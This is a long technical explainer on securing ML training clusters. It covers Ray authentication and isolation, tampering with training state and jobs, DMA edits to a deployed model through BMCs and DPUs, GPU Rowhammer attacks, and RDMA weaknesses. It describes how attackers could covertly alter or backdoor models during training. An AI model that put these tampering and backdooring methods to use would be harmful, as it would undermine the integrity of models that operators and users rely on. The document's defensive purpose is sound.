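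Resetting the optimizer state is unlikely to remove an edit to the parameters. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) describes experiments that combined parameters from two training runs and then continued training. The main effects of combining the parameters persisted whether the optimizer started afresh or used the state from either run. The experiments studied grokking, in which a model suddenly learns to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, so they are only indirect evidence about large language models.

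A checkpoint preserves whatever is in memory when the job saves it. Signing the file or recording its fingerprint can prove only that nobody changed it afterwards. Training software may not check that the parts of a checkpoint come from the same step. According to *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026), it can load parameters and optimizer state from different steps as if they were a valid current state, and the harm may not appear until many steps later. The paper deals with accidental inconsistencies, but an attacker could create one deliberately by restoring an old optimizer state alongside new parameters.

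### NVMevade: changing state on a solid-state drive

When a model's training state doesn't fit in memory, some software keeps part of it on fast solid-state (NVMe) drives and loads each piece just before using it. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) describes how the training framework DeepSpeed does this with a component called DeepNVMe. It can move tens of terabytes of training state through a reused memory buffer of a few tens of gigabytes.

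NVMevade, an attack presented at the ESORICS 2023 security conference, alters this state while it is on the drive. The attacker needs permission to read and write the temporary files, and the researchers assumed the attacker had already got past the operating system's access controls. DeepSpeed's files contained parameters, gradients and optimizer state. The attack either flipped bits in these files or replaced a file with an older version.

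Careless bit flips stopped the training within a few steps. DeepSpeed multiplies gradients by a scaling factor so that very small ones don't become zero in 16-bit form. If a scaled gradient is too large for that format, it overflows, and DeepSpeed skips the step and halves the factor. The altered gradients and optimizer states caused this repeatedly, until the factor reached its minimum and DeepSpeed stopped with an error. To make the attack less obvious, the researchers chose harmful changes that caused few overflows.

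The largest reported slowdown increased training time by 182%, which would turn a ten-day run into one of about 28 days. The researchers called this stealthy because the only differences in the job's log were the timestamps and small changes in the loss, but a team that knew how long the job should take would notice. Replacing files with older versions had almost no effect on model quality. The attack could slow, stop or degrade training but could not plant a chosen behaviour, and the researchers knew of no attack on such files that could do so.

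NVMensure, a proposed defence built into DeepNVMe, checks that each piece of data is intact and is the latest version. The 22 configurations tested slowed training by between 9.8% and 64.2%. Some used a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the data that is very hard to forge, and others used a simple checksum such as CRC-32. Such a checksum catches accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the data without changing the checksum. NVMensure protects data only on the drive, so it would not detect a value that an attacker had changed in memory before DeepNVMe wrote it out.

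NVMevade changes stored files, so it is not strictly an in-memory attack. But ordinary file-integrity monitoring would help little against it, because the training software constantly rewrites these files, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. The defence works because it is part of the software that writes the files, so it can record what each one should contain.

### Changing or restarting a job

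An attacker with job rights can change the program that produces the gradients and parameters instead of changing them directly. A Python process normally keeps the code it loaded when it started, so editing a source file won't affect a running job. The attacker can edit the file, wait for the job to restart and then restore the original. The job then keeps running the altered code, while the file on disk matches the team's repository. Failures often interrupt large runs, so the wait may be short.

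An attacker can change a job's settings instead of its code, which can be just as effective. A job might read its input location from a command-line option or an environment variable. If the attacker changes that location to another folder with the same file names, the job trains on different data and the original dataset stays intact. Other settings can turn off a filter for harmful text, change the proportions of different data sources or make the job resume from a checkpoint that the attacker has altered. Checking the dataset and source files would not reveal any of these changes. The evidence would be in the options and environment variables the job started with.

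Stopping a job destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. On 16,384 GPUs with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a stop at a random moment would waste 15 minutes on average, or about 4,100 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to restart. An attacker who always stopped the job just before it saved would prevent any lasting progress. Bishop Fox found no way to give Ray users different permissions, so anyone who can submit jobs can also stop other people's.

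Restarts can also change what the model learns. If a job doesn't save its position in the dataset, it may go back to the first examples after each restart. An attacker who repeatedly stopped the job would then make the model train too often on the early examples and never reach the later ones, without altering any data. Each stop might look like an ordinary failure. It is unclear whether the intern whom ByteDance accused of sabotage used methods like these.

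Tampering with jobs usually leaves more evidence than editing memory, because schedulers often record who submitted or stopped a job and when. These records help only if the attacker can't change them and the job doesn't run under a shared team account.

### What immutable objects protect against

Objects in Ray's object store are immutable, so a program can't use Ray to change one after creating it. If a task tries to write to an array it has read from the store, it gets an error. Immutability stops a task from accidentally changing data that others are using, and it lets Ray copy an object to several machines without synchronizing the copies.

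Immutability is a rule for programs that use Ray as intended and does not control who can access the memory. An attacker with root access can write to the shared memory directly, and other code running under the same account as Ray may be able to as well. Immutability also does not show that an object was correct when it was created. A compromised task can create a poisoned batch, which Ray will then protect from accidental changes like any other object.

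An attacker can also leave the original object untouched, create a second one and give the next task a reference to that instead. If Ray loses an object, it may rebuild it by rerunning the task that produced it, and altered code or input files would produce a different object. Someone with write access to Ray's spill files may be able to change a batch before Ray loads it back, much as NVMevade changed DeepSpeed's files. A worker also usually copies a batch into GPU memory before training on it, and Ray's rule does not apply to that copy.

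## Restricting access and separating workloads

Keeping intruders away from a cluster's memory is mostly up to the operator, and Ray's developers tell operators to enforce isolation outside Ray.

The controls below start with those that stop the most attackers for the least work. Closing a port takes minutes and blocks access to it from the whole internet, while splitting a cluster can take weeks. Most of the tests involve trying something that should fail, because a configuration file shows only which restrictions someone intended to set.

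| Step | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove public exposure | From a machine outside the organisation, try every port on every public address. All attempts should fail |
| 2 | Bind services to private addresses | Try the dashboard and Ray Client from an ordinary office computer. Only the approved route should work |
| 3 | Upgrade | Check the Ray version on every running machine, then in every stored image and laptop |
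| 4 | Require authentication | Submit a harmless job with no token, with a wrong token and with the right one. Only the last should run |
| 5 | Encrypt traffic | Send a known phrase between two machines, record the traffic and search it for the phrase |
| 6 | Separate workloads | From a job in one cluster, try to reach the ports and storage of the others |
| 7 | Limit credentials | With each account, try every write that it should not be able to make |
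| 8 | Restrict outgoing connections | From a job, try to contact an outside machine that the team owns |

An upgrade or a new startup script can undo any of these settings, so the team should repeat the tests after each change.

### Addresses and versions

A service that listens on all of a machine's addresses accepts connections from every network the machine belongs to. Saglam advises operators to look for this setting in cluster configurations, container images and Kubernetes templates, and to bind the Ray dashboard to the loopback address unless something else needs to reach it. Ray's internal services must still listen on the private network so that workers can contact the head node. Developers can open the dashboard through an SSH tunnel, which carries the connection over an encrypted session to the head node.

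Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 fixes the browser attack, CVE-2025-62593, but leaves another dashboard flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026). Up to version 2.53.0, the dashboard blocked browser requests to create or change something but not requests to delete something. A malicious web page, or anyone on the same network, could therefore delete jobs if the dashboard was reachable and had no login. Ray 2.54.0 fixes this.

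Old versions of Ray remain in places that nobody checks. Saglam lists base images, automated build machines, long-running notebook environments and files that pin package versions. Pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, shows about 4.1 million downloads of version 2.53.0 in the quarter to late October 2026, long after the fix came out. Repeated automated builds inflate this number, so it doesn't show how many clusters are vulnerable.

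### How Ray's token authentication works

A token is a secret string that serves as a password for the cluster. The operator creates it before starting the cluster and copies it to every machine and client. Ray looks for the token in an environment variable, then in a file named by another variable, then in a default file in the user's home directory. Its developers recommend the default file because people are less likely to add it to a code repository by accident.

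Every request to the cluster then carries the token, and the component that receives the request compares its token with the one the cluster started with. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, a web request without a token gets error 401 and one with a wrong token gets error 403. When a developer enters the token in the dashboard, the browser keeps it in a cookie for up to 30 days.

*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that Ray's token check covers the dashboard and internal services as well as job submission. Ray adds the check automatically to services built on gRPC, which most of its components use to communicate. Programmers must add it by hand to each new web service and could forget, so operators should test every open port separately.

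Some connections between programs on the same machine, including those to the object store, don't require a token. A program already running on a worker may therefore be able to reach the batches there if the operating system's permissions allow it. The token also doesn't protect the ports that PyTorch's distributed package opens.

### Which versions turn it on

Saglam's announcement said that token authentication would ship "as an opt-out", but Ray 2.52.0 shipped with it turned off. piwheels' *ray*, a list of package releases, dates this version to 21 November 2025, the day of the announcement. Saglam later gave the release date as 26 November, the day the advisory about the browser attack appeared.

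| Ray version | Status on 4 December 2026 | Token authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Released | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | Released, starting with 2.59.0 on 2 October 2026 | On by default for local clusters only |
| 2.61 | No sign of a release | Planned as the default for all clusters |

A Ray cluster of several machines may still have no login, even with the newest released version. On 29 November 2026, PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, still listed that version as 2.60.1. Ray's development documentation already describes 2.61, so a reader could wrongly conclude that every new cluster has a login.

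In Ray 2.59 and 2.60, a script that starts a temporary cluster on a laptop gets a token automatically. If an administrator starts a head node by hand, Ray turns authentication on only if it finds a token. Otherwise it starts the cluster without a login and writes a warning to the log. A worker started by hand doesn't use an available token unless the administrator also sets the authentication mode, and without the token it can't join a protected head node. An administrator in a hurry might get around this by turning authentication off on the head node.

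In Ray 2.61, a manually launched head node won't start without a token unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. The cluster launcher will create the token and send it to all the machines. A client whose settings don't match the cluster's will get an error instead of an unprotected connection.

The new defaults will take time to spread. The eight versions that pepy.tech lists by name made up about 53% of downloads that quarter, and all eight leave authentication off by default.

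### What a token doesn't do

Everyone on a Ray cluster shares one token, so Ray still can't distinguish between users or give them different rights. The same limit applies with KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes and gives each cluster its own token.

Tokens don't expire, so if a colleague leaves or loses a laptop, the operator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and distribute that token. The restart interrupts every running job, so operators may be tempted to put it off.

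Ray stores the token as plain text and sends it unencrypted over unencrypted connections, so anyone who intercepts the traffic can copy it. A job that runs under the same operating-system account as Ray can usually read the token file. A malicious package in such a job could send the token to an attacker, who could use it later from any machine that can reach the cluster.

Since Ray 2.55.0, operators who run Ray on Kubernetes can give each user a separate credential. According to Ray's guide, the cluster uses Kubernetes to identify the user and check whether they may access that Ray cluster. The credential can come from a company's existing login system. An operator can withdraw one person's access without restarting anything, although Ray may keep accepting the old credential for up to five minutes. After that, the operator can submit a job as that user to check that Ray rejects it.

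Separate credentials make it possible to revoke access, but they don't isolate jobs. In the guide's setup, users have a single permission that lets them submit and stop jobs, and a running job can still interfere with others.

### CVE-2025-34351: issued and rejected

Ray 2.52.0 shipped with authentication turned off by default, which led to a separate CVE. VulnCheck, a security company authorized to issue CVE numbers, published CVE-2025-34351 on 27 November 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Jonathan Leitschuh and calls the flaw an insecure default. An attacker who could reach the dashboard could still run code on any cluster where nobody had turned on Ray's new login.

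VulnCheck rejected the entry on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which supervises VulnCheck within the CVE programme. According to OpenCVE (2025), a site that records changes to CVE entries, the stated reason was that the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model. A week later, VulnCheck added that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, which already covered Ray's missing login.

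The conflict with the older entry is the better reason for the rejection, because both entries describe the same attack and two numbers for it would confuse people. The appeal to Anyscale's model only repeats one side of the earlier dispute. The default was still unsafe after the rejection. Clusters running 2.52.0 without a token were as open on 3 December as a week earlier, and a scanner that ignores rejected entries would not flag them under this number.

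### Encrypting the traffic

Ray can encrypt its gRPC connections with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, but this is off by default. When it is on, each machine has a private key and a certificate, a signed statement of its identity, and both sides of a connection check each other's certificate.

The key that signs the certificates needs the most protection, because anyone who has it can issue a valid certificate for their own machine. Ray's *TLS Authentication* includes a sample configuration that stores this key in Kubernetes, but warns against doing so in production. It also describes a test in which a worker should be able to connect to the head node using the name in the head node's certificate, but not using an address that isn't in the certificate. An operator should also check that connections without a certificate are refused.

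TLS slows Ray down a lot for small workloads and relatively less for large ones. Ray's documentation has no figures for this, so a team has to measure the slowdown on its own job.

Ray's TLS setting doesn't cover the dashboard's web traffic, which needs an SSH tunnel or an encrypting proxy. It also doesn't cover gradients, because PyTorch sends them over its own connections. An operator could run Ray with TLS, see the recording test succeed and still send every gradient unencrypted, so the test should include traffic from an actual all-reduce.

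A VPN between the machines can encrypt ordinary network traffic, including gradients. But on many large clusters, the network cards copy data directly between machines' memory without going through the operating system, so encryption software on the machines never handles it. Those clusters need network cards that encrypt data, or a separate network that only the training machines can reach. Encrypted traffic is decrypted when it arrives, so it is readable in memory unless the hardware encrypts memory too.

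### One cluster or several

Ray's developers recommend separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. The main objection is cost. For example, if four teams each need eight GPUs half of the time, at unrelated times, separate clusters require 32 GPUs in total, although the teams use only 16 on average.

If each team has its own cluster, the organisation needs 32 GPUs, and on average half of them are idle. A shared cluster with 24 GPUs would leave only a third idle. All four teams would want to train at once about 6% of the time, or (1/2)⁴, and one of them would then have to wait.

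If only one team works with sensitive data, it could have its own eight GPUs while the other three teams share 16, which again totals 24. The three teams would all want to train at once (1/2)³, or 12.5%, of the time.

| Arrangement | Security | Cost | Idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cluster | One compromised job may reach every team's data, credentials and models | 24 GPUs, one head node | A third |
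| One cluster per team | An intruder has to break into each team's cluster | 32 GPUs, four head nodes | Half |
| One cluster per sensitivity level | Sensitive work is separate, but the other three teams can reach each other's | 24 GPUs, two head nodes | A third, with more waiting |

These figures leave out backlogs, which make sharing less attractive because teams often want GPUs before the same deadline. Still, dividing clusters by sensitivity gives most organisations the best value. People should share a cluster only if it would be acceptable for any of them to change the others' models. Teams working for competing customers therefore need separate clusters, even if their data is equally sensitive.

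An operator using Kubernetes can create a Ray cluster for a single job and delete it afterwards, which avoids much of the idle time of permanently dedicated hardware. But if two such clusters run containers on the same machine, a container escape can expose both. Giving each job whole machines avoids this, provided the operator wipes the disks between jobs, since they may still hold Ray's spill files, cached credentials or an intruder's programs.

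### Settings that the platform enforces

If every team has to configure its own cluster, one of them will eventually forget something. Red Hat describes an alternative in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI workloads on Kubernetes. The "controlled network environment" automatically applies three settings to every Ray cluster that users create:

- Network policies confine traffic to the Ray cluster and block other containers.
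- Ray's internal connections use TLS in both directions, and the platform issues and manages the certificates.
- Users open the dashboard through the login they already use for the platform.

This removes the most common mistakes, since a developer who knows nothing about Ray's security still gets a closed cluster with encryption and a login. But Red Hat sells the platform, and its post describes the design without test results. The settings protect the cluster from outsiders but don't separate jobs inside it. A customer should also check whether the encryption covers PyTorch's gradients, because the post doesn't discuss this.

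Teams that write their own network policies need to test them especially carefully. Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, so a policy can appear in the configuration and have no effect.

### Who should write data, submit jobs and overwrite checkpoints

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights it needs for its work. A training cluster can divide them like this:

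| Account | Datasets | Jobs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Add new versions | None | None |
| Developer | Read | Submit | Read |
| Training job | Read | None | Read, and add new ones |
| Storage administrator | None | None | Delete old ones after a waiting period |

A training job doesn't normally need to overwrite its checkpoints. It can save each one under a new name, and many storage services can lock files against changes and deletion for a set period. An intruder with access to the job could still save a bad checkpoint but couldn't destroy the earlier good ones during that period.

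If one account can edit the stored dataset, run training jobs and replace checkpoints, an attacker who steals it can train a model on poisoned data and replace the older checkpoints that might have revealed the change. The owner would then have no trustworthy copy to compare with or restore. If the rights belong to separate accounts, stealing one leaves at least some of the evidence intact. This holds only if people store the credentials separately, so in a small team the administrator's key shouldn't be on the laptop that someone uses to submit jobs.

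Dividing these rights can be difficult. Until July 2026, even programs that only read data from Cloudflare's R2 Data Catalog, a service for organizing stored datasets, needed a token that could also write. Cloudflare's *R2 Data Catalog now supports read-only API tokens* (2026) announced the fix. However, the catalogue also issues credentials for the underlying files, with the same storage rights as the original token. An operator who restricts only the catalogue permission could therefore leave the files writable, so the test in step 7 should try to change a file directly in storage.

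Separate credentials limit what each job can access only if the jobs are also isolated from each other. If two jobs run on the same Ray cluster, one may be able to read the other's credentials, and both then effectively have the combined access rights.

### Outgoing connections

The ShadowRay attackers needed outbound connections from the cluster to open reverse shells and download malware. Limiting those connections to the cluster's own storage, an internal copy of the packages it needs and the team's image store would have blocked both.

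The list of permitted destinations has to be specific. If it includes all of GitHub, a job can download an attacker's code. If it includes the cloud provider's whole storage service, an intruder can copy the model into their own account with the same provider. The operator should permit only the team's own storage folders.

DNS needs its own rule because an intruder can put stolen data into a hostname that a job looks up, and the lookup carries the data to the attacker's DNS server even if the firewall blocks every other connection. The cluster's DNS service should resolve only approved names, and the test should include a lookup of an unapproved one. Jobs that don't need the cloud's internal credential service shouldn't be able to reach it.

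### Hardening the small team's cluster

The five people from the earlier inventory share eight GPUs and run Ray 2.51.2. They first cancel the public demonstration server's key, which allowed the server to replace checkpoints. They then give the server read access to a separate folder of finished models in a format that can't run code.

Next they close the dashboard and Ray Client to the office network. Each person now connects through an SSH tunnel with a personal key, and the notebook server can no longer submit jobs. They upgrade the cluster, their laptops and the stored images to Ray 2.60.1. This version doesn't require a login on their cluster, so they create a token. The first worker fails to join because they copied the token to it without setting the authentication mode. After they set the mode, Ray rejects a test job without a token and accepts one with the token.

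The team turns on TLS for Ray. It leaves the gradients unencrypted on a private network that contains only the cluster's machines, and accepts the risk that someone at the cloud provider could read or alter the gradients. All five members work on the same model, so the team keeps a single cluster.

The nightly job used to run with a key that could start machines. Its new key can only read the dataset and add checkpoints to a release folder. The job now runs only code that a second person has approved, with fixed package versions from an internal copy. Jobs that the five submit themselves get a different key, which can't write to the release folder.

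One test fails because the old cloud key still works. The team issued a new key without cancelling the old one, and a copy of the old one is still in a notebook. They cancel it and run the test again. Finally, they restrict outgoing connections and confirm that a job can't contact a machine they own outside the cluster or look up that machine's name.

Any of the five can still submit a job that trains on altered batches or uses a different loss function, and can stop a colleague's run. They can also copy the model through their own SSH login or give the token to someone else. *Make ray service NOT accessible from inside K8s*, a post on Ray's user forum, reports that any job can see other jobs' environment variables and that nobody can trace who submitted a job. On this cluster, the SSH log shows who was connected when a job was submitted, but if more than one person was connected, the shared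 token can't identify which of them submitted it.

The release folder is harder to attack because changes to the nightly job's code need a colleague's approval. But an insider could run their own job on the same machines at the same time. If both jobs run under the same operating-system account, the insider's job may be able to read the nightly job's key or change the model in the nightly job's memory without changing the approved code.

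## Attacks through hardware and the protections against them

The operating system enforces most of the restrictions described so far, such as which accounts can read a key or write to another program's memory. But network cards, GPUs and other devices can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write memory without involving the operating system in each transfer. DMA saves the main processor from copying the data itself. An attacker who controls one of these devices may be able to alter a training run even if every login and file permission works as intended.

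The usual defence is the IOMMU, a hardware component between the devices and main memory. It keeps a list of the addresses each device may use and blocks access to all others. It works only if the operator has turned it on, and it can't stop a device from misusing memory it is allowed to access.

### Eclypsium's attack on a model in use

Two small computers inside a server are especially useful to an attacker. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators restart or repair a server remotely, even if its operating system has crashed. The data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It handles networking and encryption so that the main processor doesn't have to. Monitoring software on the server normally can't see what either of them is running.

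In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells security software for firmware and hardware, demonstrated an attack through these components on an Nvidia computing platform. According to a CNN article carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium remotely changed the parameters of a model in use. In one test, the model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

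The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The article doesn't name the settings, so operators can't use it to check their own.

Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Both points are plausible. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, saw no reason to doubt them but called the attacks fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. The IOMMU is the standard protection against DMA attacks. But in its reply, Nvidia didn't say how many operators have turned the protections on, and Eclypsium says how well they work depends on how operators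 configure and use them.

*Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a conference talk from Eclypsium, describes one such attack in more technical terms. On Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, Lyakhov and Michael bypassed secure boot, which is supposed to let a device start only approved software. They then installed malware that runs during startup and launched a DMA attack on the host from the DPU. Their summary doesn't mention AI models, so this may not be the attack that Eclypsium showed to CNN.

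Weak BMCs give attackers a way to reach this hardware. In his 2026 slides, *LightsOut*, security researcher HD Moore classes 30% of the BMCs in a private sample from internal networks as trivial to exploit, along with 21% of those visible on the internet. These figures include BMCs with weak passwords or login bypasses. They aren't specific to AI clusters, but they suggest that operators often neglect these devices.

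Nvidia's security researchers found similar problems in BMC firmware. An attacker could tell how many of a username's first letters were correct from how long the firmware took to reject it. The firmware also stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 CISA added a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the first BMC flaw listed there.

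An operator should put BMCs and the DPUs' management ports on a separate network that only administrators can reach, and test this by trying to connect to them from a training job. The BMCs and DPUs also need firmware updates and unique passwords. The operator should also check that the IOMMU is restricting devices' access to memory, because it can be turned off or set to let everything through. Some operators turn it off to speed up direct transfers between GPUs and network cards.

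Nvidia also promotes the DPU as a security tool. Its DOCA Argus software runs on BlueField DPUs and analyses the memory of AI workloads to detect threats. Because the DPU is a separate computer, an intruder with root access to the server can't simply stop the monitor. But an intruder who takes over the DPU could read the server's memory and disable the monitor.

### What would carry over to training

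Training machines often have the same BMCs and DPUs, so an attacker could reach their memory in the same way if the same protections were off. Eclypsium's specific edits would be harder to repeat. An attacker with a copy of a model in use can work out an edit in advance because the model's parameters stay fixed, but parameters keep changing during training. At the pace estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B, the workers updated them 8 to 17 times a minute, so an edit that took a minute to prepare would be out of date before the attacker could apply it.

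An edit to the 16-bit copy of a parameter would also disappear quickly. In mixed-precision training, the optimizer overwrites that copy after each step with a rounded value from the 32-bit master copy, so the attacker would have to find and edit the master copy.

Changing the training program may be easier. Its code stays the same from step to step and runs in main memory, where the DPU attack operates. An attacker could, for instance, replace the loss function in memory, and the change would last until the job restarted. Eclypsium's demonstration makes such an attack plausible but doesn't show that anyone has carried it out.

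### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Rowhammer lets an ordinary program change memory it has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip restores every row's charge many times a second, but if a program reads the same row often enough between restorations, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

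Modern chips track the rows that programs read most often and restore their neighbours early. Attackers get around this by also reading many decoy rows, which overloads the tracking.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate GPU rather than one built into a processor. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and turned off its error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. They found eight bits they could flip across four memory banks, and each flip took at least 12,300 reads of one row between two refreshes.

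One flip was enough to ruin an image classifier in use. A 16-bit parameter of 0.01 becomes about 655 if the highest bit of its exponent flips from 0 to 1, because this multiplies the number by 2^16:

0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655

The attack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier from 80.3% to 0.02%. The attacker and the victim had to take turns on the same GPU, and the attacker had to get the victim's data placed on a vulnerable memory cell. Lin and colleagues managed this because the memory manager they used immediately reuses freed memory. They tried the same attack on models with 32-bit parameters, but none of their eight bit flips hit the bit that mattered.

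### More flips and broken error correction

Researchers published four stronger attacks in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes two that gave an ordinary GPU program control of the host's main memory. Both altered page tables, the records that translate a program's addresses into physical locations. Both also needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

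*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gained root access even with the IOMMU on. The attack first took control of the GPU's memory, then used the GPU to corrupt its driver's data in main memory. The IOMMU allowed this because the GPU needs to write there. The driver trusted the corrupted data and so overwrote parts of the operating system's kernel.

These attacks assumed that ECC was off. Nvidia recommended turning it on, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, defeated that too. Earlier attacks on GPUs read decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the latter and times its reads to avoid the chip's defences. The table gives the flips on an A6000 with ECC off:

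| Attack | Flips per GB | Greatest effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root access to the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access to the host with ECC on |

On the A6000, ECC appears to protect each block of 16 bytes separately. It repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two. Three wrong bits can register as a single error, and ECC then changes a fourth bit that was correct. With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors across four banks that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect.

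Both detected and undetected errors gave the attacker root access. After a detected error, the GPU kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker needed less than one millisecond to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. With an undetected error, the attacker had no such time limit, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attacker could gain control of memory in under two minutes.

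GPUThor can also stop training. Each detected error forces a reset of the GPU, and on the A6000 the attack caused about one such error an hour. If each repair took 18 minutes and the job saved a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a training run that depended on this GPU would make lasting progress less than 60% of the time, and the other workers would have to wait.

The risk to a cluster depends on its GPUs. GPUThor worked on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but not on any of the newer GDDR6 cards tested. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the H100 and B200. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, both of which use HBM. These results are encouraging but don't prove that HBM is safe, since a different pattern of reads might cause flips. GPUHammer also notes that error correction inside the memory chips could hide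 single flips.

Defence requires several measures. ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory, so some cloud providers leave it off by default. It is still worth turning on because it stops the weaker attacks and makes GPUThor much harder to carry out. OSG (2026), in a security notice to research computing centres, warns that a driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. It advises them to turn on ECC and make sure that the IOMMU is enforcing its limits. Clusters with vulnerable cards should also avoid running untrusted jobs on the same machine as important ones. Attackers will need less skill as tools spread. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the exploit code.

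### Rowhammer during training

None of these GPU attacks altered a model during training. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues targeted training, aiming to turn temporary changes to parameters in memory into persistent backdoors. A flipped bit in a deployed model lasts only until someone reloads the clean file, but during training its effect can carry forward into a checkpoint, as with any other edit to the parameters.

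Planting a backdoor requires much more control than ruining a model. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of backdoors planted in models already in use, notes that the vulnerable cells differ greatly from chip to chip. An attacker therefore has to map the cells of each GPU. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per GB, a particular bit has about a 1 in 500 million chance of lying in a vulnerable cell, compared with about 1 in 70,000 at GPUThor's rate on the same card. The attacker can improve these odds by choosing among many useful bits or moving the data around in memory.

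A random bit flip during training is more likely to crash the job or make the loss jump than to create a backdoor. On a shared cluster, the greater risk is that another user's job gains root access through Rowhammer and then alters the model by simpler means.

### Direct network access to memory

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends DMA to other machines. Before a transfer, a program on each machine registers a region of memory with the network card. The cards then move data between the registered regions, and with suitable hardware they can read and write GPU memory directly. Neither machine's main processor has to copy the data, and the operating system doesn't handle the individual messages. This makes all-reduce faster, but the transfers bypass firewalls and monitoring software on the host.

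Access keys protect the memory regions that programs register for remote use. When a program registers a region, its network card issues a key, which the program gives to the machines that need access. Each request to read or write the region must include the key and a memory address. The receiving card checks that the key is valid, that the address lies within the region and that the program has allowed this kind of access.

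The keys prevent a worker from writing to arbitrary memory, but they are only 32 bits long and normally travel unencrypted with the requests, so someone who intercepts the traffic can copy them. A forged request also needs the right connection details, which the attacker can read from the same traffic. Each message has a checksum, but an attacker can recalculate it after changing the contents. A compromised worker already has valid keys, and the card can't check whether the worker has falsified the gradients it sends.

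PyTorch usually relies on NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, to exchange gradients between GPUs. NCCL has traditionally left encryption and authentication to the network, so operators should assume that it provides neither unless they have checked their version. An IOMMU doesn't help here, because the network card is supposed to have access to the registered memory. The practical defences are to put the traffic on a separate network or to use network cards that encrypt and authenticate it.

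RDMA can also allow Rowhammer attacks over a network. Lin and colleagues cite Throwhammer, a 2018 attack that flipped bits this way. Requiring valid keys limits where a remote machine can write, but it doesn't prevent disturbance in neighbouring rows.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect a workload even from the people who run the machine. The hardware isolates a virtual machine's memory so the host's operating system and other virtual machines can't access it. The hardware also encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory chips. On a GPU, the protection may instead depend on blocking outside access to the GPU's memory and encrypting data travelling to and from the GPU.

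Attestation lets the customer check the setup remotely. As the protected environment starts, the hardware records fingerprints of the firmware and software and signs them with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The customer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If both checks pass, the server releases the key that decrypts the dataset or a checkpoint.

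Attestation shows which software started, but not whether the data was clean or the jobs were benign. If the small team from earlier used attestation on its Ray cluster, it could confirm that the approved version of Ray had started, but Ray would still run a malicious job submitted later with a valid token. The nightly job fetches its code after startup, so the fingerprints wouldn't cover that code. If the container image already contained a malicious package when the team approved it, the fingerprint would still match.

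The approved list is hard to maintain because training clusters run so much software. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) list operating systems, GPU drivers, communication libraries, training frameworks, data pipelines and monitoring tools among the components of distributed training. Many of these change rapidly and come from different suppliers. Each update changes the fingerprints, so someone has to decide whether to trust the new version.

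GPUHammer reports that Nvidia's confidential computing can assign one or more whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine. This prevents attacks in which two customers share a GPU's memory. Training across several machines is harder, because a virtual machine normally runs on only one physical machine. Each machine then needs its own attestation, and the software or network cards must encrypt and authenticate the gradients sent between machines. Before relying on such a setup, the customer should ask how the provider protects the links between GPUs inside each machine and the links between machines.

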